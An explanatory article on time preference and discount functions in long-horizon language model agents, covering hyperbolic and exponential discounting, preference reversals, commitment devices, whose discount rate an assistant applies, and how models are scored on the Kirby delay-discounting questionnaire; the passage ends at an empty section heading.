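# Time preference and discounting in long-horizon language model agents

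## Discount functions and preference reversals

Time preference is how much the value a chooser places on an outcome depends on when the outcome occurs. Suppose a language model runs a company's nightly import of sales figures, and one night the import fails. The model can restart the job, which brings the figures back in ten minutes but leaves the fault in place, or it can spend six hours tracing the fault and fixing it permanently. The repair is worth more but comes later, and the model's time preference determines how much the delay counts against it.

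A language model agent works over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a database and choosing each action after seeing the results of the last. Delay matters more to an agent than to a model that answers a single question, because much of the value of a long task arrives at the end, while nearly every step offers a way to finish early. The agent also chooses again at each step, so a plan to make a six-hour repair holds only if the agent still prefers the repair in the third hour, when it could instead restart the system with one command.

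A hasty choice can have causes other than impatience. An agent that restarts a job that will fail again tomorrow may care less about a result six hours away, but it may also not have realized that the job will fail again, or it may have acted quickly because its instructions sounded urgent. The vocabulary for caring less about later outcomes comes from economics and psychology. Researchers developed it to describe choices by people and pigeons, including choices about money, and it is precise enough to apply to machines.

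### Three ways to weigh a delay

Most experiments on time preference offer a choice between a smaller, sooner payoff and a larger, later one. Experimenters vary the amounts and dates to estimate the chooser's discount function, the weight between 0 and 1 that the chooser gives to a payoff at each delay. If someone values 40 dollars now and 100 dollars in 30 days equally, the weight at 30 days is 0.4.

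The weight that a discount function gives a delayed payoff reflects the whole effect of the delay, whatever the cause. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including the chance that it never arrives, and reserve "time preference" for preferring the earlier date itself. Strictly, the weight also applies to a payoff's value to the chooser, not its face amount. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, gives the example of a person who takes one apple today over two tomorrow. That person may dislike waiting, or may just have little use for a second apple, and a researcher who ignores the second possibility will overstate the impatience. For modest sums, researchers usually simplify by treating 100 dollars as worth twice as much as 50.

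The oldest of the three standard functions is exponential. With A for the amount, D for the delay and V for the value now:

V = A × δ^D

The parameter δ (delta) is the fraction of value that survives each unit of delay. At δ = 0.99 per day, each day of waiting removes 1 per cent of the remaining value, whether that day is tomorrow or next year. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson wanted to measure utility and used choices over time only as a means of doing so. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind. Economists adopted the assumption anyway, and Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest rather than to evidence that people behave that way.

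Psychologists mostly prefer the hyperbolic function:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here k, measured per day, sets how steeply value falls with delay, and a higher k means less patience. A payoff delayed by 1/k days loses half its value, since the denominator is then 2. Unlike the exponential function, this one has a discount rate that falls as the delay grows. The rate at a delay of D days is k/(1 + kD), so a chooser with k = 0.05 discounts at 5 per cent a day at zero delay, 2.5 per cent at 20 days, and less than 1 per cent at 90 days. Many economists use "hyperbolic" for any discounting with a falling rate, whether or not it follows this formula.

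The third function, called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta, keeps the exponential form and adds a single jump:

V = A if the payoff is immediate, and V = A × β × δ^D if it comes later

The weights on successive periods are therefore 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. β (beta) is a flat penalty on everything that is not available now, and it measures present bias. δ still sets patience between one future date and another. When β = 1, there is no penalty and the function is exponential again. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised this form in 1968 to describe how one generation regards the next. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to conflicts within one person's life, largely because it approximates the hyperbola but is nearly as easy to calculate with as the exponential. Laibson's lecture slides, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010), illustrate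 the drop in the discount rate with a rate of about 50 per cent between now and the next period and about 5 per cent between any two neighbouring periods after that.

### A reversal in numbers

A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 per day is offered 50 dollars today or 100 dollars in 30 days. The delayed 100 dollars are worth 100/(1 + 0.05 × 30) = 40 dollars today, so the discounter takes the 50.

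If both payoffs are delayed by another 60 days, the choice is between 50 dollars in 60 days and 100 dollars in 90. The smaller payoff is now worth 50/(1 + 3) = 12.5 and the larger 100/(1 + 4.5) = 18.2, so the discounter prefers to wait. The amounts and the 30-day gap are unchanged, but the order has flipped. This is a preference reversal, in which the discounter chooses the larger, later payoff when both are distant and the smaller, sooner one when it is close.

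The formula also gives the day the preference reverses. A person who chooses the 100 dollars 60 days before the smaller payoff is due keeps that preference for 50 days. Ten days before the smaller payoff is due, both payoffs have a discounted value of 33.3 dollars, and from then on the person prefers the 50 dollars.

An exponential discounter's preference between the two payoffs never reverses as they get closer. When the smaller payoff is t days away, the two values are 50 × δ^t and 100 × δ^(t + 30). Dividing the second by the first gives 2 × δ^30, which does not depend on t. If this ratio is greater than 1, the discounter always waits for the 100 dollars; if it is less than 1, the discounter always takes the 50. The ratio equals 1 when δ is about 0.977 per day. The table compares two exponential discounters, one with δ above that value and one with δ below it, with the hyperbolic discounter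 and a quasi-hyperbolic one. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter has a period of one day and uses the values Laibson draws the curve with, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99.

| Discount function | 50 now or 100 in 30 days | 50 in 60 days or 100 in 90 days | When the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 50 against 40: takes the 50 | 12.5 against 18.2: waits | Ten days before the smaller payoff |
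| Exponential, δ = 0.97 | 50 against 40.1: takes the 50 | 8.0 against 6.4: takes the 50 | Never |
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | 50 against 74.0: waits | 27.4 against 40.5: waits | Never |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 50 against 44.4: takes the 50 | 16.4 against 24.3: waits | Only when the smaller payoff is immediate |

A quasi-hyperbolic discounter prefers the larger, later payoff until the 50 dollars can be taken now. While both payoffs lie in the future, β multiplies both and so cancels out of the comparison. Once the 50 dollars are immediate, β multiplies only the later payoff.

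The hyperbolic discounter's preference reverses because its average discount rate over a fixed gap falls as the gap moves further into the future. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) reduces problems of this kind to one rule, under which the chooser waits while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and collects when the two rates are equal. A payoff that doubles in 30 days grows at about 2.3 per cent a day. Over a 30-day gap that starts today, the hyperbolic discounter's rate averages about 3 per cent a day, so it prefers not to wait. Over the same gap starting 60 days from now, the rate averages about 1 per cent a day, so it prefers to wait. These averages are about the same as the constant rates of the exponential discounters with δ = 0.97 and δ = 0.99, respectively.

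### Time inconsistency and what a chooser can do about it

Preferences are time-inconsistent if they change merely because time has passed. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) showed that a person who makes the best plan available today, and remains free to reconsider, will generally not carry it out, even if everything turns out as expected. Strotz proved that, if the weight on a future date depends on how far away it is, the person is sure to follow the plan only if that weight shrinks at a constant rate. At a constant rate, 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance whether viewed from 1956 or 1957, so someone who plans in 1956 how to divide spending between those two years will choose the same division in 1957.

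Strotz distinguished between a date's distance from the present and its place on the calendar. A person may value champagne on 26 September because the day is near or because it is a birthday. Only the weight given to nearness changes as the day approaches, so only that weight can lead the person to abandon an earlier plan. The same distinction applies to agents with deadlines. If the sales figures are useless after Friday's meeting, an agent that hurries on Thursday and takes its time on Saturday is not being inconsistent.

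Impatience alone does not make an agent inconsistent, either. The exponential discounter with δ = 0.97 takes the 50 dollars every time and never regrets it. Cheung concludes that a steep exponential rate predicts short-sighted choices in general but not giving in to temptation, so experimenters who want to detect the latter must allow for preferences that change as the payoff approaches.

The harm an inconsistency does depends on whether the chooser anticipates it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, call people with present bias naive if they expect to be free of it in future and sophisticated if they correctly predict it. Two of their examples set β to one half and δ to 1, so anything in a later week counts half as much as it would now.

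In the first, a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films improve each week, so missing them means a loss of 3, 5, 8 or 13, while the report brings the same later reward whichever Saturday it is written. Someone without present bias writes it on the first Saturday and loses 3. The naive person compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5 next week and puts the report off, expecting to write it then. The comparison is 5 against half of 8 a week later and 8 against half of 13 the week after that, so the naive person delays until the last Saturday and loses 13. The sophisticated person foresees putting the report off on the third Saturday, so on the second they compare a loss of 5 with half of 13, or 6.5, and write the report.

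Self-knowledge helps in that example but hurts in the second, where the person has a coupon for only one of the same four films, now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to see. The naive person plans to wait for the best film, but on the third Saturday takes 8 over half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees this choice, so waiting on the second Saturday is worth only half of 8, less than the 5 on offer. The person therefore expects to use the coupon on the second Saturday, which makes waiting on the first worth only half of 5. That is less than the 3 available now, so the person uses the coupon on the first Saturday and sees the worst film.

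The same bias thus makes people delay when the costs come first and hurry when the rewards come first. Someone who only saw the naive person put off the report every Saturday might mistake the delay for patience.

A sophisticated chooser can also remove the temptation in advance with a commitment device, an arrangement that takes away a future option or attaches a penalty to it. Strotz opens with Odysseus, who has his crew tie him up and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, then discusses Christmas clubs, savings schemes that people join despite poor returns. Strotz also admits to taking an academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine and forgoing the interest. According to Laibson, any asset that is hard to sell quickly can serve as a commitment device, including a pension or a house. Such assets made up more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion of domestic assets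 that American households held at the end of 1994, though Laibson grants that people have other reasons to own a house.

When no commitment device is available, Strotz proposes what he calls consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan that one's later self would abandon and choosing the best of the rest. He thought commitment was rarer than the theory might suggest because the future is uncertain and people will also pay to keep their options open.

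Demand for commitment is evidence that people foresee their own self-control problems. A naive person expects to behave well and sees no reason to restrict their later choices, so O'Donoghue and Rabin read the existence of Christmas clubs and alcohol clinics as a sign that people are at least partly sophisticated. The same people still overestimate their willpower, so their sophistication is only partial. An agent that writes itself a plan has not committed itself in this sense, because the plan may influence its later choices but doesn't prevent it from running the restart command.

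### What people do

The exponential model fits human choices badly. In a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, which Frederick and colleagues review, people said how much they would need in a month, a year or ten years to make up for not receiving 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20, 50 and 100 dollars, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Hyperbolic curves fit such data better than exponential ones. Experimenters have also produced preference reversals in people and pigeons. For example, a person may take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30.

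The evidence that discount rates fall steadily with delay is weaker than it looks, however. When Frederick and colleagues set aside the studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no further decline in the rest. Daniel Read compared a two-year wait with the three eight-month waits that compose it. The rate was about the same in all three, but together they produced more discounting than the two years taken whole. If people discount more when an interval is divided into shorter ones, short delays will show high rates even if the underlying rate is not falling. Many of the reversals also come from a single sitting, in which people answer one question about now and another about next month. Cheung considers it a more direct test to question the same people again when the later date arrives, but this costs more and some participants drop out.

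People discount larger sums less than smaller ones, a pattern called the magnitude effect. Thaler's respondents were indifferent on average between 15 dollars now and 60 in a year, between 250 and 350, and between 3,000 and 4,000. The implied annual rates, continuously compounded, are 139, 34 and 29 per cent. People also tend to discount losses less than gains, and in many studies a good share of participants would rather take a loss at once than wait for it. None of the three functions above produces either pattern if k, β and δ stay fixed.

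Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, asked 56 heroin users and 60 controls of similar age to choose between receiving $11 to $80 immediately and $25 to $85 after one week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving a reward they had chosen. The heroin users discounted delayed rewards twice as steeply as the controls. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which uses the experiment as its human benchmark, gives the discount rate k as 0.013 for the controls and 0.025 for the heroin users. At those rates, a reward loses half its value in about 77 days and 40 days respectively.

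A chooser with k = 0.013 would wait for the 100 dollars in the worked example, which would be worth about 72 dollars today. The same chooser would still reverse its preference if the larger payoff were 65 dollars. It would take 50 dollars now over 65 in 30 days, which is worth 46.8 today, but with 60 days added to both delays it would prefer the 65 dollars, by 30.0 to 28.1. A low k narrows the range of offers that produce a reversal but does not eliminate it.

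The difference in discounting between drug users and controls has been more consistent across studies than the values of k. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* cites a pooled analysis in which people dependent on opiates discounted more steeply than controls by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine* (2026), the mean k was also higher in the opioid group (0.084) than in healthy controls (0.045), but these controls discounted more steeply than the heroin users in the 1999 study. Averaging may explain part of this gap, since the newer figures are plain means of a very skewed distribution, which a few extremely steep discounters can raise. A k of 0.02 falls between the values for the 1999 controls and the newer ones, so whether it counts as impatient depends on which group it is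 compared with.

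## When it is rational to prefer an earlier payoff

Someone who takes 100 dollars today over 104 in a year isn't necessarily impatient. If a savings account pays 5 per cent, the 100 dollars will grow to 105. If prices rise by 3 per cent, the 104 dollars will buy only what 101 buys today. If the payer has a one-in-ten chance of going bankrupt first, even a promise of 110 is worth only 99 on average. Waiting can also have an opportunity cost, for instance if the person has to turn down work elsewhere to collect the money. These reasons apply even to someone who doesn't care about dates. Pure time preference is the separate desire to have a payoff sooner merely because it is sooner.

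An experimenter who sees only the choice can't easily tell these reasons apart. Under Tannira and Bettencourt's proposed waiting rule, slower growth in the reward has the same effect as heavier discounting by the chooser. Food spoils and money earns interest, so people should seem less patient about food even if their time preference is the same for both. Someone with barely enough to live on can save almost nothing, and would appear to have a very high discount rate on a standard test.

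Costs of waiting may also explain why people discount small sums more than large ones. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), point out that these costs matter less as the reward grows. If the trouble of waiting is worth 5 dollars, it takes away a third of a 15-dollar payoff but a negligible part of a 3,000-dollar one. *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* questions whether anyone can cleanly separate pure time preference from other reasons for discounting. Separating them at least keeps an agent from counting the same risk twice, as it would if it put the chance of a cancelled job at 10 per cent and then also discounted the job's value because jobs get cancelled.

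### The consistency argument

Economists usually defend exponential discounting on grounds of consistency. Strotz proved that someone who discounts outcomes by their distance in time will keep to a plan only if the discount rate is constant. Tjalling Koopmans added to this defence by starting from conditions on preferences instead of a formula. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) showed that simple postulates about an endless series of outcomes imply impatience, at least for broad classes of such series.

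*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) repairs technical gaps in Koopmans' argument for constant discounting and identifies two intuitive conditions at its core. One is that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what happens afterwards. The other is stationarity: if two series of outcomes start with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which series is better.

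Stationarity makes the discount rate constant. Suppose a person values 50 dollars today and 51 tomorrow equally. Under stationarity, they must also value 50 dollars in 100 days and 51 in 101 days equally. Each extra day must therefore remove the same proportion of value, however distant it is, and only the exponential function has that property. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model, because researchers use it both to justify the model and to show that people depart from it.

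Stationarity is a property of preferences held at one moment, whereas consistency is agreement between a person's preferences at different moments. Time invariance links the two. If someone with time-invariant preferences now prefers X in three days to Y in five, then next month they will still prefer X in three days to Y in five, counted from then. Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that stationarity and invariance together guarantee consistency, but that a chooser can be consistent without either. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in which a person's preferences about wine violate stationarity, yet the person and their later self agree about whether to have wine on day 10. Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in consistency but none in stationarity.

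Experiments also show that time consistency and stationarity do not always occur together. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) found that at least half of the participants were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent participants had stationary preferences, which casts doubt on present bias as the main source of inconsistency.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that an agent that can use a new list of discount weights at every step keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if each new list is a multiple of the original over the dates still to come. The ratio of Thursday's weight to Wednesday's must be the same whether the agent considers it on Monday or on Wednesday, but it can differ from the ratio of Wednesday's weight to Tuesday's.

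Suppose a client leaves on Tuesday evening, so on Monday an agent gives payoffs on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday the weights 1, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.405. The weight falls by 50 per cent from Tuesday to Wednesday and by 10 per cent between the other consecutive days. On Tuesday the agent rescales the remaining weights to 1, 0.5 and 0.45, which preserves their ratios, so its plans don't change. If the steep drop instead always came between tomorrow and the day after, Tuesday's weights would be 1, 0.9 and 0.45. A payoff on Wednesday would then be worth nine-tenths as much as one on Tuesday, although on Monday it was worth only half as much.

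Preferences stay consistent over time if the agent's horizon is a fixed end date, but a horizon that moves with the agent can make it put off a payoff forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If it cares only about the current step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per step would value collecting at the first four steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it would collect at the third. Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent whose discount weights are nearly consistent loses correspondingly little.

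Inconsistency is a fault partly because other people can exploit it. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter from the earlier example, with k = 0.05 per day, holds a claim to 50 dollars in 60 days. It would pay a dollar to exchange this for 100 dollars in 90 days, and on day 60 it would pay another dollar to change back, leaving it with its original 50 dollars minus the two it paid. A sophisticated discounter would refuse the first exchange because it would foresee the second.

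Even so, the consistency argument does not determine how patient anyone should be. It also allows discount rates that vary by calendar date, so it yields the exponential function only if the chooser treats every day alike. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2018) builds what he considers the best case for the exponential standard from a non-arbitrariness assumption and a dominance argument, then rejects it as deeply flawed. He thinks other forms of discounting are often rational.

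### A hyperbola from an unknown risk

One way to discount rationally without an exponential curve is to be unsure how risky waiting is. In 1998 Peter Sozou derived the hyperbolic function from this uncertainty, and Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, go through the derivation. It uses a hazard rate, h, which is the risk per unit of time of losing a payoff that is still available. If h is constant and known, the chance that the payoff survives until time t is

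S(t) = exp(−ht)

A chooser with no pure time preference should multiply the payoff by this chance, which amounts to exponential discounting. Now suppose that h is constant but unknown, and that the chooser's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The probability density of each value of h is then (1/k) exp(−h/k), so low hazards are likelier than high ones. The overall chance of survival is the average of exp(−ht) over these beliefs:

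S(t) = ∫ (1/k) exp(−h/k) exp(−ht) dh, from h = 0 to infinity

The two exponentials combine into exp(−h(t + 1/k)), whose integral over h is 1/(t + 1/k). Multiplying by 1/k gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This average chance of survival is exactly the hyperbolic function. With k = 0.05 per day, the payoff has a 40 per cent chance of surviving 30 days and an 18 per cent chance of surviving 90. If the hazard were known to be 5 per cent a day, the chances would be 22 and 1 per cent. The average falls more slowly because a payoff that lasts 90 days probably faced a low hazard all along. So a person who would take 50 dollars now over 100 in 30 days, but would wait for the 100 if both payments were 60 days later, may just be unsure how reliable the payer is.

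The hyperbola depends on this particular distribution of beliefs. Tannira and Bettencourt use the wider gamma family of distributions and obtain

S(t) = (1 + kt/n)^(−n)

Here k is still the mean hazard, and n measures how concentrated the chooser's beliefs about the hazard are. The discount function is the ordinary hyperbola at n = 1 and approaches the exponential as n grows and the chooser becomes surer of the hazard.

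A hyperbolic curve therefore does not prove irrationality. A preference reversal as the payoff approaches is harder to justify, because a rational chooser would lower its estimate of the hazard as the payoff survived. The updating rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) implies that the expected hazard falls from k to k/(1 + ks) after the payoff has survived s days. If k is 0.05, the expected hazard after 60 days is 0.0125. The choice is now between 50 dollars immediately and 100 dollars in 30 days. The later payment is worth about 73 dollars, so the chooser still waits, whereas a discounter who kept k at 0.05 would take the 50 dollars.

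Dasgupta and Maskin make this objection to Sozou's account, which they say predicts the opposite of the familiar reversals. The calculation above assumes that a single event would wipe out both payoffs, so the chooser's ranking stays the same. If each payoff could have vanished separately, the survival of both would be stronger evidence of a low hazard. The 100 dollars would then be worth about 82, and waiting would make the chooser more patient.

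Their own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a payoff will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either crop may ripen early. While the bird waits, the chance of an early harvest runs out for both crops. This lowers the expected value of the blackberries more, since an early harvest of them would have been worth more, so switching to the raspberries may be the better choice.

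Suppose the raspberries provide 100 calories and should ripen on day 10, while the blackberries provide 125 and should ripen on day 20. Judged from the start, each crop has a 4 per cent chance of ripening on any earlier day, and crows strip a bush with a hazard of 5 per cent a day. At the start, the blackberries are worth about 72 calories on average and the raspberries 68. On day nine, if neither crop has ripened, the blackberries are worth 89 and the raspberries 95. The bird should then switch its preference to the raspberries, and it would have no reason to commit itself to the blackberries in advance.

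A bird that inherits this habit will make mistakes if an experimenter fixes the delays. In the pigeon experiments that Dasgupta and Maskin discuss, the birds could peck a key that removed the later opportunity to switch. Few birds used the key much at first, but many that had often switched to the smaller reward learned to use it.

### Deriving the wait instead of assuming impatience

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, November 2026) derives waiting times from rewards and risks. In one of its simplest cases, the reward grows in proportion to time and the discount rate is constant. The reward's relative growth rate at time t is then 1/t. The chooser should collect when this rate falls to the discount rate, so the best waiting time is 1 divided by the discount rate.

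Suppose an agent is compiling a research report whose value grows in proportion to the hours spent on it, while a crash that would destroy the work has a hazard of 5 per cent an hour. The agent should deliver the report after 20 hours. At hour 15, five more hours would raise the report's value by 33 per cent, more than the 28 per cent needed to make up for the extra risk. At hour 25, five more hours would add only 20 per cent. The agent has no pure time preference at either hour, though an observer who compared its choices might think it had become impatient.

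Tannira and Bettencourt apply the same reasoning to other apparent quirks. If each day of dreading a loss outweighs the benefit of discounting it for another day, the best choice is to get the loss over with. Risk-averse choosers should also wait less for a reward whose growth is volatile than for one that grows steadily at the same average rate. In their retirement example, everyone faces the same risk of death at each age, but better-educated workers' wages peak later and higher, so these workers retire later and look more patient.

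These examples show that such choices can be explained without impatience, but they don't show what causes them in a given person or machine. Tannira and Bettencourt assume the discount function in most of their examples and do not derive quasi-hyperbolic present bias. They recommend that experimenters vary a reward's growth, volatility and perishability separately from the hazard of losing it. They also note that discount rates based on mortality alone would be ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals, so the risk of dying cannot explain most measured impatience.

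### Whether pure time preference is defensible

Many philosophers and some economists think that pure time preference is a mistake. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the time at which something happens is no reason to care more or less about it. Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that a society deciding how much to save should give every generation's enjoyment equal weight. Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. He argued that harm to a stranger is no less bad for happening a thousand miles away, and that if distant harms are less certain, a decision-maker should discount them only for the uncertainty.

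In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene defends zero discounting as the rational standard. Greene accepts that if discounting the future is permissible at all, non-exponential discounting is permissible too. Someone who thinks all discounting is irrational has no reason to single out the exponential form.

Weighting all dates equally causes a difficulty when the future is endless. One unit of benefit a day for ever and two units a day for ever both add up to infinity, so their totals can't be used to tell which is better. According to the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans and colleagues showed that no utility function over all consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy other reasonable postulates. Ramsey's solution was to exclude paths that are clearly worse and compare only the rest. The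 difficulty hardly matters for an agent whose task has a fixed end.

Another defence of pure time preference starts from personal identity. Someone may have less in common with who they will be in 40 years than with who they will be tomorrow. Parfit took seriously the idea that this could justify caring less about one's distant future. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers it roughly the best justification available, but argues that its standard version supports only a form of discounting that others could exploit. Even if the defence succeeds, it concerns a person's own future, so it gives an assistant no reason to discount benefits to someone else.

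Economists often permit pure time preference because they take people's preferences as given. On that view, a person who prefers a holiday this year to a better one next year has made no mistake, provided they understand what they are giving up. These economists and the critics of pure time preference disagree less about interest and risk, which even someone with no pure time preference should take into account.

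### Whose rate an assistant should use

A model that chooses on someone's behalf could apply that person's discount rate, the market rate or none. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pick one of three settlements: 1,000 dollars now, 1,100 in a year or 1,200 in five years. The user discounts money at 30 per cent a year, the market rate is 5 per cent, and all three payments are certain. The table gives the present value of each payment at each rate.

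| Rate applied | 1,000 now | 1,100 in one year | 1,200 in five years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own, 30 per cent | 1,000 | 846 | 323 | Now |
| Market, 5 per cent | 1,000 | 1,048 | 940 | One year |
| None | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | Five years |

If the user can save and borrow at 5 per cent, the market rate is the best guide to which payoff to choose. Even a very impatient user should choose the 1,100 dollars, because they could borrow against it and have 1,048 today instead of 1,000. A user happy to wait five years should also choose the 1,100 and invest it, since it would grow to 1,337 dollars. This holds even if the market rate differs from the user's own time preference. Strotz notes that someone who can save and borrow adjusts their spending until their discounting and the value to them of an extra dollar at each date together match the market rate.

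The answer changes if the user cannot borrow so cheaply. If the user owes 1,000 dollars on a credit card at 30 per cent interest, taking the money now would clear the balance, which would otherwise grow to 1,300 dollars within a year, so the immediate payment is best. To choose well, the assistant needs to know about the user's debts and savings, and asking about them may be more useful than asking how patient the user feels.

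Many outcomes, such as earlier relief from pain or a free weekend, have no market rate, so the natural guide is the user's own preferences. But a rate measured in one setting may not suit another. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, describes an experiment in which the median participant wanted 30 dollars in three months to give up 15 today, an annual rate of 277 per cent. At that rate, the settlement of 1,100 dollars in a year would be worth about 69 dollars today. Since people discount small sums more steeply, a rate inferred from 15-dollar choices would be a poor basis for a decision about a pension.

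A user with present bias has one discount rate for choices that start now and another for choices between future dates. Strotz trusted people in the mid-1950s to weigh 1960 against 1970, but worried about decisions that bring immediate satisfaction and leave them worse off later. An assistant could therefore learn the user's rate from choices in which both payoffs are some way off. This would still favour the user's earlier self over the one who wants the money today, and Strotz doubted that the ethical question of which self to favour had an answer. Whatever rate it chooses, the assistant has no good reason to add a pure time preference of its own, since the user is the one who waits.

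An assistant that averages several users' discount weights can have inconsistent preferences even if each user's are consistent. Suppose one user has a δ of 0.97 per day and the other 0.99. The assistant would choose 50 dollars now over 80 dollars in 30 days, which it values at 45.6 dollars. If both payments were 60 days later, it would choose the 80 dollars, which it would value at 18.8 dollars, compared with 17.7 for the 50. But if it recalculated the average each day, it would switch to the 50 dollars as the dates approached. Millner and Heal show that a group's preferences can still be consistent if they give up time invariance. The assistant could do this by averaging the weights once, attaching them to calendar dates and keeping their ratios fixed, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires.

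## How a discount rate is measured in a model

Researchers measure a language model's discount rate by giving it hypothetical choices and working out which rate best explains its answers, because they can't observe it waiting 30 days for a payment. Most of the methods come from experiments on people and, like those experiments, do not isolate pure time preference.

### The Kirby questionnaire

*Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* used a 27-item questionnaire that is usually named after the paper's first author, Kris Kirby. Each item offers a smaller amount today or a larger amount after 7 to 186 days. A typical item in the PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)* is "Would you prefer $22 today, or $25 in 136 days?"

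For every item there is one value of k at which the two payments are worth the same. With S for the amount today, A for the later amount and D for the delay in days, setting S equal to A/(1 + kD) gives

k = (A/S − 1)/D

Someone indifferent between 11 dollars today and 30 in 7 days has a k of (30/11 − 1)/7, or about 0.25. Someone who takes the 11 dollars has a higher k, and someone who waits has a lower one. At the other end of the set, the choice between 54 dollars today and 55 in 117 days gives (55/54 − 1)/117, or about 0.00016, so only an extremely patient person would wait almost four months for the extra dollar.

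There are three items at each of nine levels of k. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* lists the three items at k = 0.006, which offer 25 dollars in 53 days instead of 19 today, 55 in 62 days instead of 40, and 75 in 61 days instead of 55. The table shows one item from each level and the continuously compounded annual interest rate a person would earn by waiting.

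| Choice | k at which the two are equal | Annual interest from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 54 today or 55 in 117 days | 0.00016 | 6 per cent |
| 80 today or 85 in 157 days | 0.0004 | 14 per cent |
| 22 today or 25 in 136 days | 0.0010 | 34 per cent |
| 69 today or 85 in 91 days | 0.0025 | 84 per cent |
| 55 today or 75 in 61 days | 0.006 | 186 per cent |
| 54 today or 80 in 30 days | 0.016 | 478 per cent |
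| 27 today or 50 in 21 days | 0.041 | 1,071 per cent |
| 25 today or 60 in 14 days | 0.10 | 2,282 per cent |
| 11 today or 30 in 7 days | 0.25 | 5,232 per cent |

A consistent chooser takes today's money in the upper rows and waits in the lower ones. If the switch comes between the third and fourth rows, the chooser's k lies between 0.0010 and 0.0025, and the scorer records the geometric midpoint (the square root of their product), which is 0.0016. Eight such midpoints and the two ends make ten possible scores. The k values of neighbouring rows differ by a factor of about 2.5, so a chooser for whom a reward loses half its value in 420 days gets the same score as one for whom that takes 900. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Gemini, Claude and one of the Qwen models all score 0.0016, but they could still differ considerably in patience.

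Some researchers score the small, medium and large payments separately and then combine the results. *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations* takes the geometric mean of the three k values and then its logarithm, because the raw values are skewed. The combined score can fall between the ten standard scores, but each of its three parts is as coarse as a standard score.

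Real respondents rarely switch cleanly, so the scorer compares their answers with those that each of the ten values would produce and picks the closest match. The consistency score is the share of answers that agree with that value. Claude's score of 93 per cent, for instance, means that 25 of its 27 answers fit. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* treats a consistency below 80 per cent as too low to estimate k. A respondent who flipped a coin for every item would still average about 62 per cent, because the scorer picks the value that fits best.

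A simpler measure is the proportion of items on which the respondent waits. It doesn't assume a hyperbolic discount function, and *Addictive use of digital devices in young children* reports a correlation of −0.98 between this proportion and the logarithm of k. But the coin-flipper would wait on 13 or 14 of the items, about as often as a consistent chooser with a k of 0.006, so the proportion alone can't distinguish the two.

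The ends of the scale matter more for models than for most people. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports a pilot in which a Qwen model chose the later reward on all 27 items. The lowest possible score, 0.00016, is only an upper limit on such a model's k, which could be zero. A model that applied an ordinary interest rate of 5 per cent a year would also choose the later reward every time, because even the least generous item pays nearly 6 per cent. The questionnaire therefore cannot distinguish a model that is completely indifferent to delay from one that discounts at an ordinary interest rate. The 36-item version in *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming and delay* extends the scale to a k of 4.0, but its nine extra items help only with very impatient respondents.

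### Choice lists and indifference points

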